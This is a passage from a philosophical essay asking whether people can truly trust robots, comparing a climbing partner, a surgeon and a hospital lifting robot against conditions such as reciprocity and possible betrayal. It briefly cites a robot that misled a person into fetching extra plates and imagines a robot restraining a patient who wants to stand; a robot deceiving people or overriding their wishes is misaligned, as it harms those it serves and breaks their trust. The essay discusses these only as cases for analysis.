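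Hertzberg thinks the head's trust had this force because it rested on so little evidence. The more a relationship depends on evidence and calculation, the less it resembles trust. By this standard, a climber who waits for 300 clean catches is only relying on her partner, and so is anyone who treats the decision as a bet, as Coleman does.

The idea of trust without proof is persuasive as a description of friendship, but it would be a dangerous guide to choosing someone to hold a climbing rope. A partner may take his duty more seriously because the climber trusts him this way, but that won't teach him to work the brake. Such trust can't make a robot perform any better unless the robot can recognise that someone is trusting it and care about that.

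Hertzberg also explains why people trust strangers by default. If a passer-by gives someone true directions, nobody wonders why, but a lie needs explaining, perhaps by a dislike of tourists. With an unfamiliar robot, success needs as much explaining as failure, so there is less reason to give it the benefit of the doubt.

### Four conditions that robots may not meet

Wacquez and colleagues draw on both philosophers to argue that roboticists have borrowed the idea of trust between people without the conditions that make such trust possible. They name four:

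- *Reciprocity*: both people commit themselves, which changes what each of them may do and must do.
- *Possible betrayal*: the trustee could deceive the trustor for his own gain.
- *Submission to the other's judgement*: the trustor lets the trustee decide, and does not supervise him.
- *Standing to make claims*: each can tell the other how he or she ought to behave.

They argue that interactions between people and robots meet none of these. We can test that claim by comparing the climber's partner with a surgeon and with an imaginary hospital robot that lifts a patient out of bed and carries her to a chair.

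| Condition | Partner holding a rope | Surgeon | Robot carrying a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Yes, and they often swap places | Partly | No |
| Possible betrayal | Yes | Yes | No, though it can drop her |
| Submission to the other's judgement | Some | Almost complete under anaesthetic | She gives up control, at least |
| Standing to make claims | Yes | Yes | Only against the people responsible for it |

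A surgeon depends on the patient to say honestly what medicines she takes and whether she has eaten. The robot also depends on its patient, because it can carry her more safely if she keeps still, but it doesn't regard her cooperation as something she owes it. Reciprocity is probably the most doubtful of the four conditions, even between people. Baier accepts that we can trust someone who doesn't know we trust them, and Hertzberg criticizes her account partly for this.

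Wacquez and colleagues say that betrayal requires both self-interest and an intention to harm. That seems too narrow where safety is concerned. A patient could reasonably feel betrayed by a surgeon who operated with a hangover, even if the surgeon hoped she would recover. Baier's account fits better because it requires only a lack of goodwill. The carrying robot doesn't meet even this weaker condition. If it grips the patient too loosely because its designers gave speed too much weight, any lack of concern was theirs. The robot that fetched one plate so that a person would fetch two comes closer to betrayal because it misled her and benefited from her extra work, but it didn't act out of ill will or indifference.

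Submission is the condition a robot comes closest to meeting. A patient in a lifting robot's arms can't get down, and the robot controls how tightly it holds her and when it stops. Baier thinks that trusting someone usually means giving them some discretion over something one cares about, and this patient has given the robot discretion over her body. So robots seem to meet one of the conditions, at least if submission means only giving up control. But Hertzberg meant more than that. A patient may take a surgeon's word about which risks are worth running, and come to see her own illness differently as a result, but few people would let a lifting robot make that judgment for them.

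Discretion also has limits. In another of Baier's examples, a babysitter decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. The babysitter may mean well, but was not asked to paint. Most people can tell where such a job ends, but a robot that has learned to keep patients safely in their chairs might hold down a patient who wants to stand up.

The patient can shout "stop", and a well-designed robot will stop, but that is a command rather than a claim, which appeals to something the other party ought to accept. The patient can tell the hospital, "Treat me the way I deserve to be treated!", but Wacquez and colleagues think it would be incongruous to say this to a robot.

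People can also make demands of those who trust them. A climber's partner can fairly ask her to stop checking every ten seconds whether he is watching. She can check a robot as often as she likes without insulting it, which is a safety advantage of merely relying on something.

### Trust as a way of getting on with things

Wacquez and colleagues say that a sociologist might accuse roboticists of making a category error by mistaking something else for trust. But the researchers want the two fields to keep talking, so they propose a broader idea of trust as practical engagement, a way of acting in a situation before thinking about it. Trust of this kind saves effort and can involve objects as well as people. A patient whom the robot has carried every morning for a month no longer tenses when its arms slide under her, though she may never have decided to trust it.

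Wacquez and colleagues criticise the many experiments that use scripted scenes, often shown as online videos. They want to study how people behave around robots in places such as restaurants and supermarkets. They also want robots that can detect a breakdown in trust from someone's movements and respond, perhaps by explaining themselves or changing what they do. A robot that slowed down when a patient flinched would be more useful to her than one that apologised afterwards.

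Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a kind of trust that people can have in objects. To trust a climbing rope in this sense is to rely on it while putting its reliability out of mind. A runner crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes has to rely on the ground but doesn't trust it, and so tests each step. On a firm path, the same runner trusts the ground enough to think about something else.

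Nguyen also explains why people can feel betrayed by objects. Someone who trusts the ground treats it as part of her own ability to act, so if it gives way, she reacts with more than disappointment, much as she might if her hands began to shake or her memory failed. Nguyen doesn't think the ground deserves moral criticism, and accepts that trust in people can also involve goodwill or commitment. In *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, Tallant also argues, against most philosophers, that people do trust inanimate objects.

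In *Trust*, a later lecture, Baier also observes that trust has a special "feel" that people notice most when it is missing, for instance when they move from a friendly neighbourhood to a tense one. But Baier thinks trust includes a belief in the other's goodwill and competence as well, and nobody believes a path has these.

This kind of trust clearly exists, and people can have it in robots. But overtrust is also an unquestioning attitude, and it feels the same to the person who has it. The climber probably does best to question the rope thoroughly on the ground and then forget about it on the wall, where worrying would only distract her. That works because the rope won't change during the climb. A robot whose software changed overnight may feel just as familiar to the patient in the morning, so somebody else has to question it for her.

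### The case for saying that people trust robots

In *Trusting robots*, Schäfer, Esterbauer and Kubicek (2024) reject the requirement that trust be reciprocal. They define trust as a particular way a human trustor relates to a robot. This relation is asymmetric, because one person can trust another who does not trust her back. They therefore argue that people can trust robots even though robots can't trust anyone and lack the human capacities that trusting would require.

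The first step is convincing, since a patient can trust a surgeon who suspects she is lying about her drinking. The second step does not follow. The surgeon still understands that she is making herself vulnerable to him and that he could take advantage of it. He doesn't have to trust her, but he may need to be capable of trusting her. Wacquez and colleagues make the related objection that if the trustee's point of view is irrelevant, the trustor is only relying on a tool.

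A definition based only on the trustor's attitude is still useful, because researchers can measure the same attitude towards any robot and towards a human partner without first settling whether robots have minds. Most experiments that compare trust in robots with trust in people depend on doing something like this.

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argued in 2012 that people find themselves in relationships where some trust is already present, and that they often can't help trusting or mistrusting. He thought most theories of trust were wrong to start with separate individuals who weigh the risks and then decide to trust each other. Robots lack the freedom and the command of language that trust between people presupposes, but people may still place a sort of "quasi-trust" in a robot that appears to have them. People can also come to trust a machine that doesn't look or sound human, simply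 because they live with it.

This describes the patient's month with the lifting robot better than a payoff table does. *Toward an empathy-based trust in human-otheroid relations* similarly argues that trust in robots begins with empathy rather than reliability, and grows through a long history of interaction. But both accounts explain more about why people trust robots than about when they should. Appearance has also become a weaker guide since 2012, because language models now let robots make promises and express concern fluently.

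Other philosophers see this as the main danger. Masotti, in *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents*, points out that certain displays of emotion reliably signal trustworthiness in people, so users go wrong by applying the same rule to machines. Sweeney (2022), in *Trusting Social Robots*, argues that trust in a social robot has to rest on a separate judgement of the product's reliability, because engaging with such robots always involves some pretence.

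Kuipers proposes a way to make robots deserve trust without treating them as people. He thinks societies have moral rules largely because the rules make people trustworthy enough to cooperate. He uses the prisoner's dilemma to show what happens without such rules. Two prisoners each choose whether to testify against the other. If both keep quiet, each serves one year. If both testify, each serves three. If only one testifies, he goes free and the other serves four. Whatever the other does, each prisoner serves less time by testifying, so two selfish prisoners serve three years each instead of one. A driverless car designed only to minimize its own journey time might likewise push into every gap, relying on other drivers to brake.

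Kuipers wants robots to follow the norms that people follow. A car can earn trust by obeying traffic laws, signalling what it is about to do and taking its turn. It should also learn to avoid emergencies. For example, a good driver slows down when a ball rolls out between parked cars, because a child may be running after it. Kuipers suggests storing many such cases, each with a situation, an action, its result and a judgement of whether the result was good. The car would quickly match new situations to stored ones, then evaluate its choices afterwards when there is time.

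None of this requires the robot to be a moral agent that can take responsibility. Kuipers says only the people involved, such as the designer or owner, care at present whether society accepts a robot.

His proposal also shows that Baier's choice between disappointment and betrayal is incomplete. Nobody owed Kant's neighbours his punctuality, but somebody does owe pedestrians a car that stops. If the car hits a pedestrian, she can say that it should have stopped and mean more than that she expected it to. The car has broken a norm that protects her, even though the people she can blame are elsewhere.

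### Trusting a team

In *Trusting the (un)trustworthy?*, Llorca Albareda, Liedo and Martínez-López (2025) examine care robots, where the dispute is especially sharp. They separate trust into rational, motivational and personal levels. In their view, robots can be trustworthy at the rational level and, in a thin sense, at the motivational level, but people cannot have intimate relationships with them, which some care for highly dependent people requires. They propose that patients trust teams of humans and robots.

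Suppose a nurse walks beside the lifting robot. The robot's arms don't tire. The nurse can see that the patient is frightened and ask whether she would rather wait. All four of Wacquez and colleagues' conditions can hold between the patient and the nurse. The patient can tell the nurse that he should have warned her, and he can ask her to keep her arms in.

This seems the most practical proposal, provided that the nurse can affect what happens. If the robot could drop the patient before the nurse could react, his presence would reassure her without protecting her, and he might get the blame for a fall he could not have prevented. A team also deserves trust only for what its members do together. An excellent nurse and a reliable robot may still be dangerous if each lift depends on a signal the nurse often misses.

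### If a robot had feelings of its own

Most of the argument so far assumes that robots have no interests. A robot that had interests, and could be better or worse off, would come closer to meeting the four conditions. It might gain something by deceiving the patient. It might depend on her not to damage it, and it could have claims against others, such as a hospital that made it lift people who were too heavy for it.

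Feelings alone would not make a robot capable of betrayal. A dog may be very fond of its owner, but it doesn't betray anyone in the full sense when it runs off after a rabbit. Pedro could betray the head of the school because he understood that someone was counting on him and knew that the choice was his. A robot would need that understanding as well as interests, and an artificial pain reflex provides neither.

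A robot that could be trusted in the full sense could also let people down on purpose, so it would not necessarily be safer. Today's lifting robots can drop a patient because of a fault or a badly chosen objective. A robot capable of betrayal might also drop her out of resentment.

Treating a robot as if it had feelings changes the person but not the robot. Suppose two lifting robots run identical software, but one has a kind face and asks the patient how she slept. If both drop her, she may feel betrayed only by the one with the face. Wacquez and colleagues note that people often hold robots to moral expectations and react to their failures much as they would to a person's. The patient's feelings would be real, but they would not be evidence that the robot has feelings. Its question about her sleep would not be evidence either, since designers could add that to any machine.

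### What depends on the answer

The dispute matters most after something goes wrong. If a hospital tells an injured patient that the robot let her down, it is blaming something that can't be held responsible. *Should we Trust Social Robots?* (2025) warns of such responsibility gaps and concludes that people should not trust social robots for now. Calling the robot a mere tool carries a different risk. People who rely on a tool are expected to judge whether it is safe, so the hospital could suggest that the patient judged badly, even though she couldn't inspect the robot's software or brakes and may have had no other way to get out of bed.

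On Hawley's account, whoever made the commitment owes the apology. The hospital committed to moving the patient safely, so it owes her an apology even if the robot has already said sorry.

The people responsible for a robot also have to give warnings that a human trustee could give himself. Baier suggests that trust is proper only if the trusted person has had a chance to accept or reject it, and to warn the trustor if her trust is unacceptable. A surgeon, for example, can tell a patient that he has never done the operation before. A robot can't decline a patient's trust unless someone has designed it to recognise its limits, so the hospital should warn her, for instance, that the robot can't detect when she is in pain. Masotti's argument implies that a robot with a sympathetic voice needs either a different voice or a plainer warning than a robot that looks like a forklift.

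A patient's chance of being injured by a lifting robot is the same whether she says she trusts it or only relies on it. Suppose that the robot drops one patient in every 10,000 lifts, that human porters drop one in 5,000, and that the drops are equally harmful. A patient who needs four lifts a day has 1,460 in a year. Her chance of being dropped at least once in that year is $1 - 0.9999^{1460}$, or about 14%, with the robot and about 25% with the porters. Only the porters could betray her or be sorry, and if she chooses them for that reason, she accepts nearly twice the risk of being dropped.
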